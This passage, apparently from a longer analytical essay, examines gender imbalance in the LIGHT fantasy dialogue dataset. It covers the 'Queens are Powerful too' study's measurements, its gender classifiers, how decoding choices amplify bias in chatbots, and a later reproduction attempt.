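5. Two workers played a pair of characters in one location. On each turn, a worker wrote a line and could add an action, such as stealing something, or a gesture, such as a wink.

An imbalance at one step can carry over to the next. For example, if the worker who describes a castle mentions a king and his knights but no queen, later workers have no queen to write about.

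The researchers discarded nearly half of the material from the first trials and revised the tasks until they rejected fewer than one in 30 submissions. They looked for poor English, modern objects, profanity and workers who ignored their personas, but they report no check on the balance of women and men. They had chosen fantasy partly because workers would share an understanding of it, which would keep the world consistent. That shared understanding can also include stereotypes about which roles women and men have.

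### The imbalance at each stage

In *Queens are Powerful too*, Dinan and colleagues counted women and men among the characters, in the personas and in the dialogue:

| Stage | Female | Male | Male share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters with a stated gender | 159 | 258 | 61.9% |
| Gendered references in personas | 439 | 1,238 | 73.8% |
| Gendered words in dialogue | about 5,000 | about 14,000 | 73.4% |

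The only published figure for dialogue is a percentage, so the word totals in the last row are estimates from the size of the training set. The male share rises from the characters to the personas, then stays almost the same in the dialogue. The rows are not strictly comparable, since the first counts characters and the others count words.

The first row also leaves out the 1,460 of 1,877 characters that annotators labelled neutral. Some are animals, and others are people whose personas don't mention gender. Annotators' guesses may have widened the measured gap, but the true gap could also be larger than the table shows. A worker who imagined a male blacksmith had no need to mention his gender, whereas names like "wife" and "queen" include it. If workers stated gender more often for women than for men, they imagined many of the neutral characters as men.

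The second row is high partly because personas are written in the first person. The character is usually "I", so most of the gendered words describe somebody else. One character, whom a worker named "women", washes clothes and cleans the home while her husband serves in the royal army. The only gendered words in her persona are two uses of "husband". The king's chief wife describes herself through the king, her father, her sons and her husband, which adds eight male words, including pronouns, and only two or three female ones.

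Men's personas can have the opposite effect. A character named "husband" tries to be strong, provide for his family and be good to his wife, and the only gendered word in his persona is "wife". These references would cancel out if the game had equal numbers of women and men, and each group described itself in relation to the other equally often.

Dinan and colleagues take the surplus of male references as a sign that many characters are defined by their relationships to men. That is plausible, but the published total is not broken down by the character's gender, so it doesn't show whether women in particular are described this way. For example, a description of a male servant who obeys the king also adds a male word to the total.

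Deference to powerful men has the same effect in dialogue. In a conversation that Urbanek and colleagues print, a servant polishing a king's sceptre calls him "king", "lord", "sir" or "sire" seven times, and the only woman either of them mentions is the queen.

### Comparison with other dialogue datasets

Dinan and colleagues chose LIGHT for their experiments because it had the highest male share of six datasets. The other five include Daily Dialog, which has everyday conversations for learners of English, and Empathetic Dialogues, which has crowdworkers' conversations about emotional experiences.

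| Dataset | Gendered words as a share of all words | Male share of gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| LIGHT | 0.94% | 73.4% |
| Reddit | 1.32% | 69.8% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.076% | 65.9% |
| Daily Dialog | 1.02% | 59.0% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.07% | 53.5% |
| ConvAI2 | 1.28% | 50.1% |

The preprint and the published paper both report that 0.076% of the words in Wizard of Wikipedia are gendered, about a twelfth of the proportion in LIGHT, and their other figures also match. The low figure may be partly because many Wizard of Wikipedia conversations are about topics rather than people, but it could also be a misprint for 0.76%, which would be in line with the other datasets. A misprint would not affect the male share.

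The word list also lacks "hag" and "wench", which Dinan and colleagues say are common in LIGHT. Adding them would lower the male share and make the game look more balanced, but it wouldn't show that the dataset treats women better, since both words are insults.

### From a persona to a conversation

The paper presents the persona of a character named "wife", then a dialogue she takes part in. Her family married her off about five years ago, and she cooks and cleans so that her husband can come home to a meal and a tidy house. Her persona has five male words and no female ones.

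In the dialogue, she meets a merchant. He talks about making money, and she notices the dust. She suggests he come back once she has cleaned the room, but he wants to set up his booth there. She doubts he will find customers and returns to her cleaning. He says that is a good idea and that they should both do their jobs, and she tells him not to take that tone with her.

The wife questions the merchant's business plan and has the last word, so Dinan and colleagues are not quite right that she discusses only her cleaning duties. But the worker did make housework her main activity, and extended it from her own home to a room where a stranger wants to trade.

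The paper gives this conversation as an example of stereotyped dialogue, but it contains no gendered words. It therefore doesn't affect the 73.4% male share of gendered words in LIGHT, and anyone who relied on that measure would miss the example.

The researchers conclude from such examples that biased personas often lead workers to write even more biased dialogue. They suggest this could be stereotype priming, in which exposure to a stereotype makes people more likely to think in terms of it. A simpler explanation is that the workers were following instructions to use their personas. Urbanek and colleagues read at least two dialogues from each worker, partly to catch people who never did so.

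There is good evidence that personas influenced the dialogue. Urbanek and colleagues trained a model to pick the real next line from 20 candidates. It was right 68.1% of the time when given only the earlier dialogue, and 73.3% when also given the speaker's persona. There is less evidence that the dialogue made the bias worse, since the male share of gendered words was about the same in the personas and the dialogue.

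### Why annotators objected to so few personas

Dinan and colleagues asked three annotators to read each persona and report any content that was or might be offensive. An annotator who objected then chose a category (racist, sexist, classist or other) and gave a reason. At least one annotator objected to just over 2% of the personas, or about 40. The researchers removed these personas and the dialogues that used them.

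Nobody objected to any of the six female personas that the paper gives as examples of gender bias. They include the wives above, a daughter who spends most of her time on chores, and a farmer's wife who helps him with the animals. Nobody objected to a seventh example in the preprint by Dinan and colleagues either, a woman with syphilis who sells sex in a tavern to support herself.

A likely reason for the low figure is the wording of the question, which asked about offensive content. One farmer's wife who likes animals isn't offensive, and the stereotype becomes clear only when a reader compares many personas and sees how often the women are wives who clean. The annotators may also have found these roles normal for a medieval village, or shared the assumptions of the workers who wrote the personas. A strict voting rule can't explain the figure, because one annotator's objection was enough.

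Interviews in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) support the explanation about wording. Participants noticed that ChatGPT portrayed men as strong and women as emotional or hesitant. Some were concerned about these stereotypes but did not find them offensive. Similarly, when Dinan and colleagues evaluated their chatbots, asking people to guess a speaker's gender worked better than asking them directly about sexism.

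The 2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how common stereotypes are in LIGHT. The printed examples don't provide a better one, because the researchers selected them. A fairer test would record every character's work and family ties, then compare the women with the men.

### The medieval setting

On their project page, Dinan and colleagues attribute the surplus of male characters to two probable causes, that crowdworkers wrote the whole game and that biases are common in fantasy and medieval settings. The second could also be used to defend the dataset, since a worker who wants a believable castle may put a man on the throne and a woman in the kitchen.

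The preprint replies that there is "no obligation to recreate historical biases", and that writers can invent a fun world in which the sexes are equal. The published paper omits this sentence but still points out that the world is fictional. The reply is a convincing answer to the defence, because a game with mermaids and orcs has little historical accuracy to preserve. However, the setting may still have affected what workers wrote.

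The other datasets provide mixed evidence about the setting's effect. Crowdworkers also wrote ConvAI2, which has no fantasy setting and almost equal numbers of female and male characters. This suggests that the setting matters more than the workforce, though ConvAI2's workers were inventing ordinary people and may have drawn on their own lives. Reddit has no medieval setting either, but its male share is within four percentage points of LIGHT's.

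When Dinan and colleagues later asked workers to create new LIGHT characters, they gave a female adventurer as an example and told the workers to avoid stereotypes. The workers still created three times as many men as women. Because the fantasy setting hadn't changed, we can't tell how much of the imbalance came from the setting and how much from the workers' own habits. To separate the two, researchers would need to have the same people write characters for a medieval castle and for a modern city.

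In *Gender bias in video game dialogue*, Rennick, Clinton and colleagues (2023) analysed 50 professional role-playing games from 1986 to 2020, with fantasy, science fiction and modern settings. Women made up 29% of the characters and spoke 35% of the words. In LIGHT, 38% of the characters with a stated gender are female, so paid amateurs writing fantasy may have produced a more balanced cast than professionals did.

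The lowest and highest shares of female dialogue both came from King's Quest, a series of fairy-tale adventures. Women spoke 6% of the words in the sixth game and 80% in the fourth, which has a heroine. Across all 50 games, women's share of the dialogue rose by 6.3 percentage points per decade.

In *Daggerfall*, another fantasy game, the program gives ordinary townspeople a random gender but makes every guard a man, though the designers could have randomized guards too. LIGHT's workers had no such rule, but many of them may have followed a similar one out of habit.

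Stereotyped roles are also common among chatbot characters, whose writers can choose any setting. On the website Character.AI, users create characters for one another to talk to. In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, Lee and Joseph (2025) studied the opening messages of 2.1 million characters. These messages often give the user a role in the story and tend to present the user as more feminine and less powerful than the other characters.

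In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) examined 2,468 Character.AI descriptions, 1,468 of them for the most popular characters. Most of the romantic characters were masculine, such as boyfriends and husbands, and many descriptions put the user in a weaker position, for instance as the character's assistant. Such characters also appear in modern settings, and one of the ten most popular in Lee and Joseph's data is a billionaire chief executive. However, romance has its own conventions, and a surplus of men has a different meaning on a site where many users are looking for a fictional boyfriend.

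### Equal numbers and equal portrayal

ConvAI2 is close to balanced by every count in the paper, with 1,109 female and 1,048 male characters, and 1,283 references to women and 1,148 to men in its personas. These counts don't measure whether it portrays women and men alike. Suppose half the personas in a collection are women who moved house for their husband's career, and the other half are men whose wife looks after the children. If each persona contained one gendered word, the male share of those words would be exactly 50%, even though only men are described as having careers.

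Stories by recent language models show that this can happen in practice. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) analysed 62,873 bedtime stories that 16 models wrote from prompts differing only in whether the child was a daughter or a son. In stories for sons, words about agency (action and achievement) were 8.5% more frequent, and words about communion (warmth and connection to others) were 6.7% less frequent.

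These differences are small. Agency words rose from 32.1 to 34.9 per 1,000, less than half a word in a 150-word story, and the count included every character in the story. But all 15 models with enough usable stories showed a difference in the same direction, although the result for one was uncertain. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) also found an effect from the label alone. Compared with a persona of no stated gender, a male persona raised the story's bias score and a female persona lowered it by less.

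A surplus of women doesn't remove stereotypes either. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had ten models write story openings about people in 106 occupations. Women were the main character at least 80% of the time in 35 occupations, and men in only five. The researchers then ranked the occupations from most male to most female in the stories and compared that order with people's ratings of how male each job seems. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.46 to 0.74. Every model's ranking matched these ratings more closely than it matched actual employment in the United States.

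Giving a female character more dialogue can also have mixed results. Jessie, a character in the 1997 game *Final Fantasy VII*, has 32 lines in the original and 301 in the 2020 remake. Rennick and colleagues found that the share of her dialogue that demonstrates competence fell from 22% to 10%, while the share that reveals her personality rose from 56% to 82%, mostly through flirting with the hero. Because she speaks so much more in the remake, the number of lines that demonstrate competence still rose from seven to about 30.

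Counts of characters also leave out who talks to whom. In *You Talkin' to Me?*, Khan, Griffiths and colleagues (2026) recorded the speaker and listener for lines in 38 film screenplays. Among the lines where they could infer both genders, a man spoke to another man in 40.2% and a woman spoke to another woman in 6.7%. The rest were split almost equally between men addressing women and women addressing men.

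Khan and colleagues then looked only at scenes with at least as many female speakers as male ones. Women addressed men in 44.6% of the lines and other women in 12.7%, and the researchers conclude that attention still goes mainly to men. But by their own count, women were the listeners for 53.9% of the lines in these scenes, which contradicts that conclusion. The selection also includes scenes with one woman and one man, where the woman has no other woman to address.

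Every dialogue in LIGHT has two characters, so the gender mix depends entirely on which characters the game pairs. If the game drew pairs at random from the characters with a stated gender, 38% of the conversations would be between two men and 15% between two women. The characters' ratio of 1.6 men to each woman would become 2.6 to 1 among same-sex conversations, even if every worker wrote about women and men in the same way.

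## Speaking about, to and as a woman or a man

In 2020, Dinan and colleagues proposed measuring gender separately for the person being discussed (ABOUT), the person being addressed (TO) and the speaker (AS), because a count of gendered words combines all three. In the invented line "My lord, I am the blacksmith's wife, and my father sends his regards", a woman is speaking (AS female) to a man (TO male), mainly about another man (ABOUT male). Three of the four gendered words, or 75%, are male. If her mother had sent her regards instead, the male share would be 25%, although the same woman would be speaking to the same man.

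The distinction between speaking about, to and as a woman or a man matters to chatbot developers, who might want a bot to play a female character but speak to and about everyone in the same way. A single total that combines all three can't show whether the bot does this.

Word lists also miss words whose gender depends on context. Dinan and colleagues give the examples "bag", which insults a woman in "old bag", and "cup", which suggests a man when somebody wears one. Other phrases suggest gender without stating it. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, tested 316 descriptions of physical features, such as "a chiseled jawline". They asked 304 people in the United States how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had each feature. Participants associated 53% of the descriptions significantly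 more with one gender than with the others. These ratings may reflect stereotypes rather than how writers use the phrases, but a word list would miss the associations either way.

### Labelling eight datasets

Dinan and colleagues wanted a classifier that could recognise gender in each of the three roles. No existing dataset had labels for all three, so they combined eight that each covered one or two. Besides Wikipedia and the dialogue collections already described, they used Funpedia (Wikipedia sentences rephrased in a chattier style), Image Chat (conversations about pictures) and Yelp reviews.

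| Dataset | Role | Male | Female | Neutral or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | ABOUT | 10 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Funpedia | ABOUT | 19,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | ABOUT | 6,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Image Chat | ABOUT | 39,000 | 15,000 | 154,000 |
| Yelp | AS | 1 million | 1 million | none |
| ConvAI2 | AS and TO (each) | 22,000 | 22,000 | 86,000 |
| OpenSubtitles | AS | 149,000 | 69,000 | 131,000 |
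| OpenSubtitles | TO | 95,000 | 45,000 | 209,000 |
| LIGHT | AS and TO (each) | 13,000 | 8,000 | 83,000 |

The LIGHT figures show why it is useful to separate speaking about, to and as a woman or a man. Men speak about 62% of the lines whose speaker has a known gender, which is also their share of the characters with a stated gender. But 73% of the gendered words in the dialogue are male, so the excess must come partly from whom the characters address and discuss, not just from how many men the game contains. However, the speaker's gender is unknown for four fifths of the lines.

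Only about 9% of the Wikipedia paragraphs labelled male or female are about women, roughly half of women's share of biographies. Rounding to the nearest million may explain part of the gap, and errors in labelling pages by their pronouns may explain more of it.

Software guessed some of the other labels. For Image Chat, a program wrote a caption for each picture, such as one about a girl with a pink umbrella, and the researchers took the gender from the caption. For Yelp, they used only the high-confidence guesses an earlier classifier had made about the reviewers' gender. Many of those reviewers probably mention a husband or fit a stereotype, so the reviews may make gender look easier to recognise than it is.

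When the speaker's or listener's gender was unknown, the researchers assigned "male" or "female" at random and changed the label between passes through the data. This let them keep the text without teaching the classifier to favour either answer. They also repeated examples of the less common genders, because a classifier trained on the raw Wikipedia data could be right more than 80% of the time by always answering "male".

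### Testing the classifier

The classifier starts from a network with the same design and pretraining as BERT. It converts a text into a list of numbers, x, and each possible label into another list, c. The score for a label is

score(x, c) = x₁c₁ + x₂c₂ + … + xₙcₙ

and the label with the highest score is the answer. Training adjusts the network so that the right label gets a higher score than the wrong ones. Dinan and colleagues trained one classifier for each role and a combined classifier for all three.

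The researchers didn't trust the automatic labels enough to use them for the main test, so they collected 2,345 new sentences. Crowdworkers received personas that stated a gender and chatted in character about a Wikipedia biography. Annotators then rewrote each line so that most people would guess it was about, to or by a woman or a man, for example by changing "my kids" to "my son". The annotators also rated how certain the guess would be. A line about coming home from football practice would make many people think of a man, but they couldn't be sure.

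These are the percentages of test sentences that each classifier labelled correctly, averaged over the male and female examples. Guessing at random would score 50%.

| Trained on | ABOUT | TO | AS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABOUT only | 70.4% | 44.4% | 67.8% |
| TO only | 50.1% | 49.4% | 50.4% |
| AS only | 47.0% | 57.3% | 78.2% |
| All three roles | 62.6% | 78.3% | 72.2% |

The paper reports an overall accuracy of 67% for the combined classifier, the highest of the four classifiers. But the combined classifier's scores for the three roles average 71%, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong.

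Dinan and colleagues conclude that classifiers trained on one role fail on the others, and that gender is therefore expressed differently in each. The results only partly support this. The classifier trained on TO labelled almost everything "male" and failed even on its own role, so its failure on the other two is uninformative. The one trained on ABOUT did nearly as well on AS as on ABOUT. The best support comes from the classifier trained on AS, whose accuracy fell from 78% on speakers to 47% on the people they were discussing.

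The annotators sometimes confused the roles too. One, who had to make a bee farmer called Alexsandro sound like a woman, added "How about you ma'am?" The annotator marked the result "certain", but "ma'am" indicates the listener's gender, not the speaker's.

Ordinary dialogue is also much harder to classify than lines rewritten to reveal gender. On held-out text from ConvAI2, OpenSubtitles and LIGHT, the combined classifier identified the speaker's or listener's gender only 54% to 60% of the time. Errors in the labels would lower these scores, but the scores suggest that a single line usually reveals little about the speaker's gender.

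The crowdworkers may also have been playing a role. About two thirds of them were men, and a man with a female persona writes what he thinks a woman would say. A classifier can therefore score well by learning how people imagine women talk. Dinan and colleagues acknowledge that workers might portray another gender inauthentically and leave the question for later research.

### Wikipedia without its gendered words

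Gender is easier to recognise in biographies. Dinan and colleagues trained a classifier on Wikipedia alone to label paragraphs as male, female or neutral, and its accuracy averaged 81.8% across the three classes. The average fell to 78.6% when they deleted every word on their list of gendered words and retrained it, and to 73.3% when they deleted names as well. Random guessing would give 33%.

Deleting the names unexpectedly raised accuracy on women's paragraphs from 75% to 83%. But accuracy on neutral paragraphs fell from 74% to 55%, so the new classifier probably just predicted "female" more often. The average accuracy is therefore a better measure of the effect of deleting names than the accuracy for any one class.

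This test shows that the remaining text is enough to recover gender, but not that it is unfair, since words such as "league" can reveal gender through occupation. When Bolón Brun and Gullón Altés balanced the occupations and used only common adjectives and nouns, their program was right 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Occupation may therefore account for much of the higher accuracy in this test, though their program also had far less text.

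Dinan and colleagues describe an ideal future in which a classifier would predict gender little better than chance without explicitly gendered words. But as long as women and men had different careers, the classifier would do better than that even on text written by perfectly even-handed editors.

The same paper lists the words most over-represented in each gender's biographies. It ranks words that occur at least 500 times by P(word | gender)/P(word), whose logarithm is the PMI. These are the top five of each kind:

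| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | steamed, actor, kisses, towed, guest | finance, presiding, oversee, survives, disagreed |
| Adjectives | feminist, lesbian, uneven, transgender, feminine | akin, vain, descriptive, bench, Sicilian |
| Adverbs | romantically, aground, emotionally, sexually, happily | ethnically, intimately, soundly, upstairs, alongside |

The words "sexy", "blonde" and "pregnant" appear further down the women's list. The emphasis on romance, appearance and sexuality resembles what other studies of Wikipedia found. But the list also includes "steamed", "towed" and "aground", which describe ships. Writers often call a ship "she", and many ships have a person's name, so the software probably misclassified some articles about ships as biographies of women.

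The men's list looks almost random, perhaps because the maximum value of this ratio, like that of PMI, is much lower for men. Even a word that appears only on men's pages scores barely higher than other words, so small chance differences can determine the order.

Dinan and colleagues also used the combined classifier to score about 65,000 biographies. It estimated the probability that each paragraph was about a man, and a page's score was the median of these estimates. Men's pages averaged 0.90 and women's averaged 0.042, or a confidence of 0.958 that they were about women. The researchers suggest that women's biographies may contain more gendered text.

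That would fit the evidence that writers mark women's gender more often. However, the classifier was almost certain about the typical page, with a median score of 0.99 for pages about men and 0.00085 for pages about women. The lower average confidence for men must come from a minority of pages with low scores, some of which may be mislabeled.

Among the longer biographies, the ten that score most female include that of the film actress Linda Darnell, but also those of the politicians Shirley Chisholm and Patsy Mink. Five of the ten that score most male are about conductors. The paragraph in Darnell's biography that scores most female says she paused her career because of her husband. The score helps find such passages, but a person still has to judge them.

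### Generating text "as" a woman

Dinan and colleagues next used their classifier to steer a chatbot. The classifier labelled 250,000 Reddit comments for each role, and they put the label in front of the comment as a control token while training a model. They then gave the model a label and had it reply to 1,000 lines from ConvAI2. For comparison, they trained another model with labels based on a word list.

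| Label given to the model | Gendered words in 1,000 replies | Male share |
|---|---|---|
| AS a woman | 227 | 51.0% |
| TO a woman | 246 | 48.0% |
| ABOUT a woman | 1,151 | 19.7% |
| Female, from word list | 1,158 | 18.2% |
| AS a man | 402 | 71.6% |
| TO a man | 372 | 75.0% |
| ABOUT a man | 800 | 91.6% |
| Male, from word list | 1,459 | 94.8% |

Replies written "as" a woman contain roughly equal numbers of female and male words. The researchers attribute this to the classifier's training data. In ConvAI2, fewer than half of the gendered words in lines by female characters are female, and in OpenSubtitles only a third are.

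The counts don't show whether the replies sounded like a woman's. In the printed samples, the model wrote "Awwww, that sounds wonderful" when writing as a woman and "You can do it bro!" when writing as a man. Both fit recognisable stereotypes of how people write online. When given the label for text about a woman, the model wrote in one reply that a girl can't be a superhero, so a label meant only to set the topic could also lead to prejudiced replies.

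Differences between real authors can be much subtler. Wan and colleagues trained a model on ratings from their readers and applied it to descriptions of characters in 100 works of fiction from before 1923. On a seven-point scale of association with women, descriptions of male characters scored 4.06 when the author was a man and 4.22 when the author was a woman. Male and female authors described female characters similarly.

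### Offensive language

To see how gender relates to abuse, Dinan and colleagues ran the combined classifier on dialogue that already had "safe" and "offensive" labels. These are the percentages it classified as male, out of all the lines it classified as male or female:

| Role | Safe lines | Offensive lines |
|---|---|---|
| ABOUT | 81.0% | 70.7% |
| TO | 44.7% | 60.2% |
| AS | 42.3% | 65.1% |

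Offensive lines were more often about women than safe lines were, and the classifier more often labelled them as written by a man to another man. The results for speakers and listeners are hard to interpret because they are the classifier's predictions. If it had learned to associate swearing with men, it would label offensive lines "male" whoever wrote them.

The ABOUT result is more reliable, since the text often states the gender of the person being discussed. The 20 most frequent words in lines confidently classified as about women, excluding very short and common words, included 15 that were explicitly gendered, sexual or swear words. The equivalent list for men included five. This count groups neutral words such as "girl" with insults, so it doesn't measure how much abuse each gender received.

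### What researchers use now

The classifier and its data were part of ParlAI, Facebook's software for dialogue research. ParlAI's *General Discussions* page shows that its owner archived the project in November 2023, making it read-only. No single tool has taken over. Researchers now tend to study one role at a time, often using a large language model to label text or testing the model itself.

A language model can replace the word list for counting references to people. Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024) tested this on Spanish in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*. Every Spanish noun has a grammatical gender, so a simple count of masculine and feminine nouns would include words for objects such as tables and chairs. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo list the nouns and pronouns in each sentence, decide which referred to people and give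 their gender. It was about 89% accurate on 100 sentences they had labelled by hand.

In a sample of 1,000 sentence pairs from the European Parliament, a short English word list matched 55 gendered words. The model found 677 references to people in the Spanish versions, about four male for each female. In Spanish news text, there were between five and six male references for each female one. Part of this imbalance is grammatical, because Spanish, like German, has a generic masculine. The method also doesn't distinguish between speaking about, to and as a woman or a man, so addressing a female chair adds a female reference just as discussing her does.

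Tests of TO now often change the information a chatbot has about its user. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took real requests to ChatGPT and generated answers for users with different first names. One request asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Giving teaching projects to a woman and engineering projects to a man would count as a harmful stereotype. Because answers vary at random, the researchers subtracted cases where the stereotype was reversed.

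A language model classified under 0.1% of the pairs of answers as containing a harmful gender stereotype. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing stories, where it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo but stayed below 1% for the newer models. Eloundou and colleagues note that changing the name does not detect bias triggered by differences in what women and men ask or how they write.

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses matched conversations to test whether hints about a user's gender change the films a model recommends. In one version the user's messages contain hints, such as a hobby or a favourite food, and in the other they don't. Both end with a request for five films. However, GPT-4o wrote the conversations, so the hobbies used to hint that a user is a woman may themselves be stereotypes.

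Researchers have studied the AS dimension by asking models who wrote a text. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models 212 questions that contained no clue to the writer's identity. GPT-4.1, Grok-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku named a gender for nearly every question, usually male, while GPT-5 almost always declined. One model attributed a question about preparing for a cruise to a woman, on the grounds that women plan their holidays in advance. The prompt invited the models to guess, so the results don't show how often they assume a writer's gender in ordinary conversation.

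Language models have also made it harder to identify a writer's gender from text. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), GPT-3.5, Gemini and Llama 3 rewrote texts by writers of known gender, and classifiers then labelled the writers as male too often. The effect was small (Cohen's d = 0.37), but it means that a classifier's labels for recent text may partly reflect a language model's edits.

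## How dialogue models exaggerate the imbalance they learn

About 73% of the gendered words in LIGHT's dialogue are male. If a chatbot trained on LIGHT also makes 73% of its gendered words male, it has reproduced the imbalance in its training data. If its share is higher, it has amplified the imbalance. A simple measure is

amplification = male share in the output − male share in the training data

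A share of 80% in the chatbot's replies would be an amplification of 7 percentage points.

Researchers can compare the share of male words in a model's output with the share in its training data only if they count both with the same word list. The prompts should also resemble the training data, because a model trained on balanced text will still mention kings if users keep asking about them.

### How a model's probabilities become words

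A separate procedure, called decoding, uses a language model's probabilities to pick each token. Suppose each gendered noun in a reply has a 0.73 probability of being male. If the program samples words according to their probabilities, about 73% of these nouns will be male. If it always picks the likelier gender, all of them will be male, an amplification of 27 percentage points, even though the model's probabilities are the same.

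Real conversations soften this effect because they usually contain some clue about gender. In this invented example, the average probability of a male noun is still 0.73:

| Topic of conversation | Share of conversations | Probability of a male noun | Likelier gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| A king and his knights | 50% | 0.95 | Male |
| A village | 30% | 0.65 | Male |
| A queen | 20% | 0.30 | Female |

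If the model always picks the more likely gender, 80% of its gendered nouns are now male, 7 points more than in the training data. Most of this amplification comes from the village, where the conversation contains few clues about gender and the model picks a male noun in every uncertain case. If the context always determined the gender, there would be no amplification.

However, programs choose individual words, not genders. Suppose the probabilities are 0.35 for "king", 0.25 for "queen", 0.20 for "lady" and 0.20 for "maid". A female noun is more likely than a male one (0.65 to 0.35), but the most likely single word is "king".

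Many chatbots of this period used beam search, which looks for a reply that is likely as a whole. With a beam size of five, the program keeps the five most probable partial replies, extends each by one token, and again keeps the five most probable, until the replies are complete. This favours generic replies. "I serve the king" suits many conversations, so it may be more probable than any one sentence about the queen's escaped falcon, even if sentences about the queen are more probable in total. Sampling would often produce a sentence about the queen, but beam search would tend to return "I serve the king".

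Programs that sample can also exaggerate an imbalance if they use a "temperature" (T) below 1. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.9, probabilities of 0.73 for male and 0.27 for female become about 0.75 and 0.25.

### The chatbot trained on LIGHT

In *Queens are Powerful too*, Dinan and colleagues tested whether a chatbot amplifies LIGHT's imbalance. They pretrained a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on about 2.2 billion examples from Reddit. They then fine-tuned it on LIGHT, with no remedy for bias, to serve as their baseline.

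The researchers gave the model LIGHT conversations that it had not seen in training, generated the next line with a beam size of five, and compared it with the line the crowdworker had written. They sorted the conversations into four groups by the gendered words in the crowdworker's line. They also tested a model that had trained only on Reddit. These are the male shares of the gendered words in the two models' replies:

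| Gendered words in the human reply | Share of test replies | Reddit, then LIGHT | Reddit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 88% | 74% |
| Male only | 27% | 90% | 82% |
| Female only | 8% | 78% | 53% |
| Both | 5% | 80% | 63% |

The paper emphasises the third row, where the human used only female words but nearly 78% of the baseline's gendered words were male. In one of these conversations, a character asks an angel her name, and she answers that it is Abigail. The crowdworker's next line compliments her on the name. The baseline instead confused the two speakers and their genders, writing "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom."

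The 78% figure does not prove amplification by itself, because the groups are based on the human replies, which the model wasn't given. A model that ignored the conversation and made 73% of its gendered words male, as in its training data, would score 73% in every group, including the female-only one, without amplifying anything. The real figure is only five points higher. In the male-only group, the same comparison between human and model replies would suggest that the model favours women, since 100% of the gendered words in the human replies were male, against 90% in the model's.

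Calculating the male share across all replies avoids this problem. The paper doesn't report that share, but it gives the size of each group and the percentage of words in it that are gendered. If replies are about equally long in every group, weighting the groups by these two figures gives a male share of about 88% for the baseline. The same calculation gives 73.5% for the human replies, almost exactly the share in LIGHT's training data. The amplification is therefore about 15 points, which is much better evidence than the 78%.

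The baseline model also used gendered words more often than the crowdworkers did. Gendered words made up roughly 2.8% of the model's words and 1.7% of the crowdworkers', and about half of the model's gendered words occurred where the human reply had none. Offensive language increased much less, proportionally. A classifier labelled 14.25% of the model's replies as offensive, compared with 13.0% of the human ones.

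### How much came from Reddit

Reddit's own imbalance might explain the excess, since 70% of its gendered words are male. The results for other models make this unlikely. Besides the Reddit-only model, Dinan and colleagues tested one fine-tuned on ConvAI2, the nearly balanced collection of everyday conversations. The output shares in this table are estimates by the same method:

| Training | Male share in the latest training data | Male share in replies to LIGHT conversations | Difference |
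|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 70% | 74% | +4 |
| Reddit, then LIGHT | 73% | 88% | +15 |
| Reddit, then ConvAI2 | 50% | 71% | +21 |

The model in the last row has the largest difference, 21 points, even though it was fine-tuned on balanced data. Amplification can't account for all of that, because the prompts were conversations full of kings and knights, and the model had also learned from Reddit.

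The Reddit-only model's male share was about the same as in the human replies. Fine-tuning on LIGHT then raised it by 14 points, although LIGHT's male share is less than four points higher than Reddit's. Most of the excess therefore appeared during fine-tuning. Researchers would need a model trained on LIGHT alone to find out whether Reddit contributed indirectly.

Generic replies are a plausible cause of the amplification. The baseline's male share varied by only 12 points between the four groups, compared with 29 for the Reddit-only model, so fine-tuning seems to have made the choice of gender depend less on the conversation. After very common words were excluded, the 20 most frequent words in the baseline's replies included "sorry", "hear" and "glad", but only two gendered nouns, "king" and "knight". Dinan and colleagues acknowledge that the model overused stock phrases and that this can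 affect bias. Sampling replies from the same model would test this explanation directly. If the male share fell to about 73%, the decoding method would be responsible for the amplification.

### An attempt to repeat the experiment

Eaton and Naghavi (2022), in *[Re] Reproduction and Extension of "Queens are Powerful too"*, repeated the experiment with the same pretrained model, which has 87.5 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. Emily Dinan told them where to find the model and which training settings to use. Eaton and Naghavi reproduced the main effects of the remedies, but not the baseline's surplus of male words.

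In Eaton and Naghavi's version, the baseline's male share was 42% where the human reply had only female words, 52% where it had only male words, and 45% to 46% in the other two groups. About 30% of the model's replies contained only female gendered words, and 20% contained only male ones. Eaton and Naghavi conclude that their results support the original paper's main claims, but the claims they set out to test were about the remedies. They mention the lower male share as the main difference from the original results.

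One of the two explanations they suggest is that they trained the model differently, stopping when its predictions on held-out text no longer improved. Their model's replies did share more words with the human ones. But its male share varied by only 10 points between the groups, slightly less than in the original. It should have varied more if the model had also followed the conversation more closely in its choice of gender.

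The other explanation is that the two studies used different word lists. Eaton and Naghavi counted with a list of 1,049 gendered words and suspect that the original study used a shorter one. That would fit the higher frequency of gendered words in their baseline's replies, 5.5% to 7.7% compared with 2.4% to 3.7% in the original's. The choice of words can matter a great deal in LIGHT. For example, Dinan and colleagues mark "guard" as a gendered noun, and guards are common in a fantasy setting like LIGHT's.

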